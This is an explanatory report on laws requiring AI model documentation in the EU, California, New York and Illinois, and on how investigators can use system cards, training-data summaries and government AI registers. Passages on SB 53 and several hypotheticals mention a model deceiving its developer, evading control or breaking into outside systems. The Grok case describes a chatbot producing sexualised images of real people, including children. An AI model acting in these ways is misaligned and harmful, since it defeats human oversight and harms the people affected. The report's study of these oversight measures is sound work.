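# Mandated AI Model Documentation as a Basis for Investigating Harms

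## The records the law requires and who may read them

Model documentation is the set of records that an AI developer keeps or publishes about how it built and tested a model, what limits it set and why it decided to release the model. The most familiar kind is the system card (some firms say model card), which a developer publishes alongside a new model to report its intended uses, test results and safeguards. Developers used to write such documents voluntarily, but laws in the European Union, California and elsewhere now require them to, and determine which records the public may read and which go only to officials.

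When a company has let a model act by itself in tests connected to the internet, an investigator might open the system card to find out whether anyone first checked if the model would break into outsiders' computers, and what they found. In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over cybersecurity incidents. Bonta alleges in his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A system card may contain a full answer to the investigator's question, a short summary or nothing at all, and each of these can be lawful.

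### From voluntary cards to legal duties

The documents began as proposals by researchers. In 2018 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues published *Datasheets for Datasets*, which proposed documenting datasets the way electronics makers document components, with a sheet stating their characteristics and operating limits. A datasheet would explain why someone collected the data, what it contains, how they gathered and cleaned it, and which uses it does not suit. A year later Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed a companion for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Their card, a page or two long, stated the model's intended uses and broke down its performance by group, because a good average score can hide a face classifier's poor performance on darker-skinned women.

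Both proposals were voluntary, and a firm that followed one could leave out whatever it liked. As models became more general, developers expanded the model card into the much longer system card, which includes results of tests for dangerous abilities such as helping with weapons or hacking. From 2023, several developers also published safety frameworks, in which a firm sets out in advance which severe risks it will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

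In the findings of *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but complained that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The statute lets a developer meet its reporting duty inside a system card. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends mandated transparency on the grounds that it suits a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Because the law adopted a format that firms had designed for their own purposes, an investigator should not expect these documents to read like accident reports.

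### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and are used to build chatbots, agents and other products. Every provider must document certain information for authorities and for firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. These duties began in August 2025. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these providers, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

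A voluntary Code of Practice explains the Act's requirements in more detail. Signing it is one way for developers to show compliance, but those that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements. The Code's documentation section, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Transparency Chapter*, commits signatories to compile technical documentation before they put a model on the market and provides a Model Documentation Form for doing so.

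The Form combines the information that two annexes to the Act require. The first fields cover who made the model, when they released it and which earlier model, if any, it derives from. The next cover its architecture and size, the kinds of input and output, the licence and distribution channels, and the uses that the developer intends or forbids. Further fields cover the training process and the reasons for the main design choices, followed by the type and source of the training data and how the developer selected it, cleaned it and tried to detect unsuitable sources and bias. The last fields cover computing power and energy. The file includes results of tests for dangerous abilities only for the most capable models, whose developers have additional duties. The Form has no field for complaints or incidents.

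Each item on the Form is labelled for its intended readers, who may be the AI Office, national authorities, or "downstream providers" (firms that build products on the model). Officials receive information from the file only on request. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and may ask only for items strictly necessary to its task. A national authority, such as one examining a recruitment tool built on another company's model, sends its request through the AI Office. Whoever receives the information must protect its confidentiality. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the file but does not require it.

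Downstream firms have more access. They receive the items labelled for them, and they can request more if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to meet their own legal duties. The developer must answer within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional, though trade secrets remain protected. A small company selling a chatbot for clinics can therefore have a stronger claim to information about the underlying model than a university laboratory that studies it.

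Signatories to the Code update the documentation when the facts change, and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model went on the market. Harm often comes to light after a developer has altered the model, so investigators may need the documentation that was current when the harm occurred. But under the Code, developers answer the AI Office's requests with information "in its most up-to-date form", so an official investigating last year's events would be wise to ask specifically for last year's version.

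A provider that releases its model under a qualifying free and open-source licence does not have to compile this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. A firm that becomes a provider by modifying another firm's model has to document only the modification.

The training-data summary is the one record that every provider of a general-purpose model must publish. The Commission's template, issued in July 2025, covers the main public datasets, licensed and user data, synthetic data, and a list of the web domains that supplied the most content. For most providers, that list covers the top tenth of domains by volume. A provider that keeps training the model on new data updates the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change.

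The Code's chapter on safety and security adds a safety report for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. In it the developer describes the model, the severe risks it considered, the tests it ran and their results, the safeguards, and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. The developer sends the report to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market, and revises it if it finds reason to doubt its earlier conclusions. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The report covers the question about break-ins, because the Commission names cyber offence and loss of control among the risks that providers must address. The Commission also names harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which California's law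 leaves out.

The AI Office can request documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Article 101 of the Act caps fines on model providers at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These fines also apply to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an official request.

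The rules above apply to models. The Act has separate documentation rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, and those records would often relate more directly to the harm a person suffers. According to the European Commission, a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed these rules until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. Until then, someone investigating a hiring tool in Europe may find that the law requires documentation only for the model inside it.

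### California

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding year.

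SB 53 focuses on "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that encourages one person's suicide, or a model that rejects qualified tenants because of their race, falls well outside this definition, so the law does not require a developer to write about either.

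A large developer must publish and comply with a safety framework, which the statute calls a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it treats a capability as dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and risks from using its models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new text with a justification. A rival or a reporter can then compare versions and ask why a commitment was removed.

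Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use, as well as a way for the public to contact the developer. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps they took under the framework.

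The law limits how fully the investigator's question can be answered in two ways. It requires only "summaries", so the developer does not have to provide test logs, prompts or scoring rules. It also requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to third parties, and sharing a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it does not count. A company can therefore build a model, run it in-house for months and let it act freely in security tests without having to publish a report on it.

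SB 53 instead sets up a confidential channel for internal use. Large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which normally lets anyone request government records. The statute expressly allows officials to share incident reports and employees' reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it has no similar provision for the internal-risk summaries.

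Frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The term covers injury or death resulting from loss of control of a model or from theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A model that broke into a small company's servers and made it lose a week's trade would probably not qualify, unless it had also deceived its developer in that way. Members of the public can file reports too, though the office need not review them. The reports are confidential, but from January 2027 the office will publish anonymised, aggregated information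 about them once a year.

Developers may redact parts of the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator can therefore know that something is missing and that a complete copy exists.

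SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids large developers from making them about compliance with their own frameworks. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances does not violate the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, and only large developers are liable, so a frontier developer with revenue under $500 million must follow the rules on reporting and false statements but faces no penalty under this statute for breaking them. A $1 million penalty is small for a firm with billions in revenue, and the publicity of a lawsuit is probably the greater deterrent.

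California's other relevant law, AB 2013, covers more developers because it has no revenue or computing threshold, but it requires less detail. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data before they offer a system, or a substantial modification of one, to Californians. The requirement also covers systems released since January 2022. The documentation is a high-level summary that includes the sources of the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. AB 2013 sets no penalty, which leaves enforcement to general consumer and competition law. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged the law in federal court.

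### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Its section on published records, the New York Legislature's *Transparency requirements* (2026), follows California's almost word for word. One difference that may prove useful is that New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" them. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It lets the state office that receives internal-risk summaries share them with other government bodies, and directs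 it to consider sending them to the Attorney General. Large developers must register with the state. Registration had opened by mid-November 2026, when the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Registration starts in January 2027, and the main duties begin a year later. The law adds a new requirement, an annual audit by an independent third party, on terms set out in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of what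 the developer has published, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe. Large developers must also provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. According to the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the purpose is to help others verify claims about models.

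Congress could still override the state laws. A Senate draft from September 2026 would do so and give the federal government power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

### Who writes each record and who may read it

The table covers the EU and California in full. It gives New York one row because the records required there largely duplicate California's, and it includes Illinois for its audit requirement.

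| Record | Author | Permitted reader | Update rule | Maximum penalty for falsehood or omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Model provider | AI Office on request; national authorities through it | When facts change; old versions kept until 10 years after market release | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU information for downstream firms | Model provider | Firms building on the model | Kept current; extra information within 14 days of a request | As above |
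| EU training-data summary | Model provider | Anyone | Every six months if training continues, or after a significant change | As above |
| EU safety report | Provider of a model with systemic risk | AI Office; the public sees a summary where necessary | When earlier conclusions become doubtful | As above |
| California safety framework | Large frontier developer | Anyone, subject to redactions | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
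| California transparency report | Frontier developer; large ones add risk summaries | Anyone, subject to redactions | Each new or substantially modified model | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| California internal-risk summary | Large frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services staff with a need to know | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | $1 million per violation |
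| California incident report | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services; officials may pass it to other government bodies | Within 15 days of discovery; amendments optional | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| AB 2013 training-data summary | Developer of generative AI | Anyone | Each new system or substantial modification | None in the statute |
| New York equivalents of the SB 53 records (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, with wider sharing inside government | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; large developers only |
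| Illinois audit report (from January 2028) | Independent auditor | Anyone, with redactions | Yearly | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Only in the last row does somebody other than the developer write the record, and no such record is due before 2028.

### What would make a record a basis for investigation

A record provides a basis for investigation if it helps someone do at least one of four things: decide whether to open a case, direct later questions, test a developer's claim, or hold the developer to a statement or duty. To decide whether to open a case, an investigator must be able to read the record before having any legal power over the developer, and the record must contain enough detail for them to notice a problem. To direct questions, the investigator needs names and dates, such as which test, model version or outside evaluator was involved, so that they can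 request something specific. To test a claim, an outsider needs enough of the method to repeat the work or check the arithmetic. A developer can be held to a statement only if it is definite and dated, and someone has standing to enforce it.

A newspaper that finds its web domain listed in the European training-data summary has a reason to open a case, and its obvious first question is which articles the developer copied and when. The list identifies domains rather than individual articles, so it cannot show whether a particular article was in the training set.

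A safety framework may contain no facts about the model under investigation, so it is little help in testing a claim. But a large developer in California breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, which makes the document a strong tool for enforcing the developer's commitments when they are specific. A commitment such as "We will not release a model that crosses this threshold without these safeguards" is enforceable, but "We will take test results into account" hardly is, and SB 53 leaves the wording largely to the developer.

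A record's usefulness also depends on who holds it. If an unreleased model broke out of a test, the most relevant Californian document might be the internal-risk summary held by the Office of Emergency Services. Officials there could use it to frame questions, but a journalist could not use it. A campaign group that reads a public system card can spot a doubtful statement and complain about it, but it cannot sue for the penalty under SB 53. It can look for a claim under another law, because SB 53 leaves existing rights and remedies intact.

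Even the Attorney General would need more than the card. Suppose a developer reported that its model showed no tendency to attack outside systems, and the model later attacked one. The card records what the company told the public and when. But the good-faith exception depends on what the company knew at the time and whether its statement was reasonable. The evidence for that is in test logs and internal messages, which none of these laws requires the company to publish.

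## Finding the records and judging how complete they are

Before asking a developer for test logs or internal messages, an investigator should know what the developer had to publish and whether it did. The investigator needs to work out which records the law requires for the particular model, find and date them, match them to the right version, and list any that are missing. Records can be missing for several quite different reasons.

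### Assembling the file

Suppose a newspaper wants to know whether OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its 2026 models, on the paper's articles. The records required by law depend on when and where OpenAI released the model, how much computing power it used in training, and how much revenue it has. The EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 each require a public training-data summary that covers Sol. SB 53 probably requires a transparency report too, but the newspaper would learn little from it because it covers risks unrelated to copyright.

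Sometimes the release date alone determines whether a record is due. The AI Act's duty to publish summaries began on 2 August 2025, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish them for models that were already on the market. Providers may leave out information about these older models that they can't recover, but they must state and justify the gap. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, as the think tank Open Future pointed out in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). If the company had released it a week earlier, it would have had until August 2027 to publish a summary.

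Finding a summary takes persistence, because the Act requires providers to publish it "in the same context" as the model but doesn't specify where. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz tried search engines and AI chatbots, then searched model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports by hand. Two of them work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which was still having trouble finding summaries in August. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that its researchers came across the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral more or less by accident. OpenAI kept its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

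Investigators can now start from searches that others have done. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* is a running list that links to every summary the lab has found and names the models for which it has found none. Free Systems' *Model Cards* covers system cards in a trading-card format that lets readers compare what AI laboratories disclose and look for gaps. Anyone who plans to say publicly that a record does not exist should still write down where and when they looked, because the developer may respond with a link to it.

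They should also save a copy of whatever they find. A developer can edit a web page without telling anyone, so Blankvoort and colleagues archived each summary as a PDF before grading it. One summary, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, was hard to archive because its page was interactive and exported badly.

The newspaper would get stuck trying to match a record to a model. The lab found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for Sol or Terra, another model in the series. The lab notes that if OpenAI built Sol on top of Luna, it may not owe a separate summary unless the two differ so much that Sol counts as a new model. The newspaper doesn't know how the models are related, so it should ask OpenAI, which does, whether Luna's summary covers Sol. If OpenAI says yes, the newspaper can treat that summary as the company's statement about Sol. If OpenAI says no, a record is probably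 missing.

Other companies cause the same difficulty in different ways. Google has published a single document for a whole family of models, even though it says it trained them in significantly different ways. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family, and these often differ in important ways, including the date each model reached the market. An investigator who uses the summary of another model in the family could therefore get both the facts and the legal deadline wrong.

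### Three explanations for a gap

Each gap on the investigator's list has one of three explanations: no law required the record, a law required it but the developer ignored the law, or the developer published a document without a real answer in it.

The right response depends on why the information is missing. If the developer broke no duty, a complaint to the regulator will fail and make the complainant look careless. The better course is to ask the developer to disclose voluntarily, or to look for another law that applies. If the developer ignored its duty, the complaint is simple: the investigator names the model, gives its release date and states that there is no document. An empty answer is harder to complain about, because the investigator has to show what an adequate answer would have contained.

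Microsoft's Phi-4 shows how easily the three can be confused. Blankvoort and colleagues found a file with the model titled "Data Summary", laid out much like the Commission's template. Where the template has a question about public training data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information, which does not answer the question. The section on user data was missing. The researchers gave the file a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. But Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, so it does not owe a summary for that model until August 2027, and it never labelled the file as one. The file may therefore be a poor voluntary document rather than an inadequate response to a legal duty.

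A short answer can still be informative. Bria, which makes image generators, trained its Bria 3.2 model only on licensed data, about which the template requires relatively little detail. Its brief summary earned a B+ and an A.

In other cases the missing information is obvious. The lab found that by August 2026 most providers had admitted using Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without identifying which version. Common Crawl releases dated collections, so a newspaper that knew the version could search it for its own pages. Some companies did not name their crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), and publishers need those names to block them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter out illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did.

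Most seriously for the newspaper, the lab reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the Commission's template requires a list of the main domains. The lab was applying its own reading of the Act and the Commission's guidance, and it is up to the AI Office and the courts to decide whether a summary without that list breaks the law. Still, a complaint about an empty answer is about as strong as it can be when it cites a specific field in an official template.

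### How many training-data summaries exist

In January 2026, almost six months after the duty began, Blankvoort and colleagues could find only four summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria. The researchers looked first at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. The AI Office could not yet impose fines, which probably explains much of the delay.

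To grade the four summaries and the Phi-4 file, the researchers broke the template into 242 small checks, such as whether the provider gave its name and, separately, its contact details. One researcher scored each check as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and another verified the scores. They gave more weight to the more important checks and did not penalise a model for checks that did not apply to it. The Swiss summary scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, compared with 33% and 25% for Phi-4. This showed that even a small public project could complete the template properly, which undercuts any claim that the form is unworkable. But the Swiss developers did not have commercial secrets of the kind that OpenAI or Google might want to protect.

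Fines became possible on 2 August 2026, and by 7 August the lab had found 39 summaries and judged that 20 models lacked one. Its undated running list has since grown to 80 summaries and 46 models without one. The list now includes summaries from all six companies that had published nothing in January. It also includes summaries from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, whereas in August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax.

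Those figures do not give a compliance rate of 80 out of 126, because some summaries cover several models, while the lab counts missing summaries model by model. The 80 also include documents for old Microsoft models, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, that are not due until 2027. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and GPT-5 appears on neither list. Being on the missing list does not prove that a company is generally secretive. Bria is listed for a newer model, although it received good grades for earlier ones.

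The grades are more useful to an investigator than the totals. None of the graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI scores above C+ on either measure, and most of those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta get a D+ for usefulness. The top grades go mainly to smaller developers and public projects. The threat of fines seems to have led the large companies to publish something, but not much that a copyright owner could use. According to the lab's list, the AI Office is now investigating compliance with the summary duty. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission's first use of its new powers included questions about copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity.

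California's AB 2013 has produced a similar result. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all posted documentation, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), and Anthropic, whose documentation is the most detailed, attempted every item in the statute. But none of the documents is specific enough to help anyone protect their personal data or copyright. They are still worth reading, because a company describes the same training data in its Californian and European documents. If one mentions a source that the other leaves out, the newspaper can ask the company about that source.

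### How much developers disclose overall

Training data is only part of what an investigator might need. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of the broadest measure of what AI companies make public. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the effects of a model once people use it. The researchers asked the companies to report on their own practices, and gathered the information themselves for the six that did not.

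The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. Someone investigating a harm would most want the information about use and effects. Companies were more open about their tests for capabilities and risks, but often did not explain the methods well enough for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model, so an outsider can't rule out that a model did well because the answers were in its training data.

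The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The latest fall is partly due to the researchers changing the indicators and adding companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but withheld both in 2025, though it remained one of the highest scorers. An investigator who can't find such a figure in a company's current documents should check older ones before concluding that the company never published it.

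The index is a good guide to where the public record is thin, but a low score does not show that a company broke the law. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) compared the index's original 100 indicators with six major government policies, including the EU's AI Act, and found that 57 were not covered by any of them. California's later SB 53 concentrates on severe risks and would not close most of that gap.

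Safety frameworks need a different check because they contain promises rather than facts. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded the supporting quotation and their reasons for every score, so a reader can check a judgement without repeating the whole assessment. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

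The standard behind these percentages is demanding, and some of the same researchers helped write it. AI companies have also had far less time than airlines to develop their practices. It may be fairer to compare the companies with what they have already shown they can do. A framework that combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion would reach 54%, three times the median.

The wording of these frameworks matters more to an investigator than their scores. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. All the companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often using words like "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. Several judged risk partly by comparison with competitors, so their standards could fall together. The Midas Project, a watchdog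 group, has based complaints on alleged departures from these frameworks, but such loose wording makes departures hard to prove.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification. SB 53 now requires a justification for material changes, so omitting one could be a violation. The scores predate that rule, so an investigator should check them against the current text of each framework.

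### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, shows what happens when firms decide for themselves whether a publication duty applies to them. The law covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for race and sex bias within the past year, and they must post a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool.

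The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75. Ratios below 0.8 are a common warning sign in American discrimination cases.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not tell which employers the law covered, so they did not conclude that those for which they found no audit report, about 95% of the sample, were breaking it.

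The law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer whose recruiters read a score alongside the applicant's CV can decide that its tool falls outside the law, and it does not have to publish or explain that decision. A missing audit could therefore mean that the employer uses no tool, that it uses one it considers exempt, or that it is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

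The audits that employers did post are hard to interpret for the same reason. Nearly all reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also have stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not cover it. The published audits therefore can't be assumed to be a representative sample of hiring software.

An official with access to employers' internal information could resolve the ambiguity, but New York City officials made little effort to do so. State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Among 32 companies the department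 had reviewed, it found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases. Candidates rarely know that software rejected them, so a system that relies on their complaints will miss most violations.

The newer laws on AI models leave less to the firm's judgement because they use numerical thresholds. But the main threshold in both SB 53 and the EU's rules on systemic risk is the computing power used in training, which is among the details companies disclose least. If a mid-sized developer publishes no transparency report, an outsider may be unable to tell whether its model fell below the threshold or the developer broke the law. Registration in New York and Illinois should help with the largest companies, because a registered developer has already accepted that the law covers it, but the list will not include developers that wrongly believe they are exempt.

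### Government registers of AI systems

Governments also publish records of the AI systems they use, and the US federal inventories show how a record can lose information as it grows. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, compared the inventories for 2023, 2024 and 2025, which grew from 710 entries to 3,611. Most entries had no identifier that lasted from one year to the next, so the researchers had to match them by title, description and agency, checking uncertain pairs by hand. They linked 1,332 uses of AI across the 2024 and 2025 inventories.

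Federal agencies, like New York's employers, have some control over how much they must disclose. In 2025 they had to describe monitoring, appeals and potential harms only for deployed uses that they classed as "high-impact". Of 272 matched uses that agencies had classed in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety, 44 were no longer classed as high-impact a year later. Agencies moved 28 of these straight to "not high-impact", which required no explanation, and they gave none for 18 of the 28. Another category did require a written justification, but the Department of Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries in that category.

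Some answers disappeared even though the category had not changed. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs disclosed whether the system used personally identifiable information for nearly all the uses where it had to. In 2025 it left that question blank for all 159 such uses. The Department of Justice did the reverse, leaving every answer blank in 2024 and none in 2025. The researchers found that whether answers appeared or disappeared usually depended on the agency filling in the form, not on the AI system.

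An answer can vanish from the inventory because the government dropped the question, or because the agency reclassified the system, left the field empty, or changed how it uses the system. These all look the same to someone reading only the latest release. An investigator therefore needs the earlier releases and each year's instructions, which show whether the agency still had to answer. The agency's own website is also worth checking. Veterans Affairs completed most of its missing risk answers after an April 2026 deadline and moved its remaining uses to categories that did not require them, but the consolidated file did not distinguish such updates from unanswered questions.

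Canada's newer register, which the government released in November 2025, has a different weakness. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies, and finds that the register systematically obscures how much discretion officials keep, what training they receive and how they handle uncertain results. Departments use 86% of the systems internally, to make their own work more efficient. The entries do include each system's purpose, users, developer and data sources. Someone who suspects that software influenced a decision about them might therefore learn which department uses it and who built it, but would be unlikely to learn whether an official could overrule it.

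*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) separates information that a register never requests from information that an agency fails to supply. It compares 8,368 records covering 72 countries, using 23 types of information that registers might include. The US inventory covers 21 of these types, but its entries had answers for only 55% of those on average. Argentina's and Singapore's entries were 100% complete, but their registers cover only five and eight types, respectively. The US inventory was also the only one with a place for information about appeals.

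A percentage of completed fields is nearly meaningless until the investigator knows how many fields there were and what they covered. This also applies to AI companies, since a developer can complete every part of an SB 53 transparency report without mentioning the harms the law leaves out.

### Full records and empty ones

None of these scores measures whether a record is true. Blankvoort and colleagues graded each summary's text without access to the training data, so a developer could leave out an embarrassing dataset, fill in every field and earn an A. The transparency index scores disclosure, and the framework study scores written commitments, whether or not the company keeps them. Bommasani and colleagues describe the same weakness in social media companies' moderation reports. The companies rarely gave outsiders enough access to check the figures. Common standards for reporting test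 results would make some claims about AI models easier to check, but an investigator will usually need evidence from outside the document.

A full record is still valuable when it contains specific facts. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, X had to report how many moderators it employed for each language. It reported more than 2,000 for English and at most two for several others, including Polish and Dutch. A critic could use those numbers without first proving that X had broken any rule, and if X had understated its staffing, it would have had a reason to correct them.

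Gaps in a record can be just as useful, particularly when an earlier version is still available. In 2024 Veterans Affairs reported that its Care Assessment Needs Score, which uses patients' medical and social histories, included race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status as factors. In 2025 it left the questions about data and demographics blank. The inventory does not indicate that the system had changed. A reporter can ask the department whether the 2024 answer is still correct.

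The Department of Homeland Security's Hurricane Score is an even better lead. Officials used the score in managing people's cases, and the department acknowledged that an inaccurate score might lead to stricter requirements for an individual. In its 2024 inventory, the department listed bias as a risk and reported a process for contesting the outcome. In 2025 it no longer mentioned bias, removed country of origin from the listed factors, and said the law barred an appeal. It explained none of these changes, and it retired the system in July 2026. Das, Vashistha and colleagues could not tell from the inventory whether officials had changed the score or only its description. A lawyer for someone whose case the score affected could ask for the version in use on the day of the decision and for the department's reasons for changing the entry.

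## Deciding from a published record whether to investigate

A reporter can ask a government department about a changed register entry with little effort or risk. But a regulator that opens a case commits staff for months, and officials and editors will be slower to listen to a campaign group that has made a weak accusation. Neither the regulator nor the campaign group needs proof of harm at this stage, but both need a specific fact in the public record that the developer should explain.

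A published record usually gives reason to investigate in one of three cases. The developer has not published a document that the law requires, has left out information it promised to include, or has published a document that conflicts with what it did or wrote elsewhere.

### A required document is missing

The European Commission's case against the social network X depends partly on whether a document exists. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could ask Grok, X's built-in chatbot, to alter photographs of real people. It made some of them, including children, appear undressed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images Grok produced at 23,000 or more.

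The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X on 26 January 2026 under the EU's Digital Services Act. It will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks from adding Grok, and whether X carried out a separate risk assessment of Grok and sent the Commission a report on it before deployment (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

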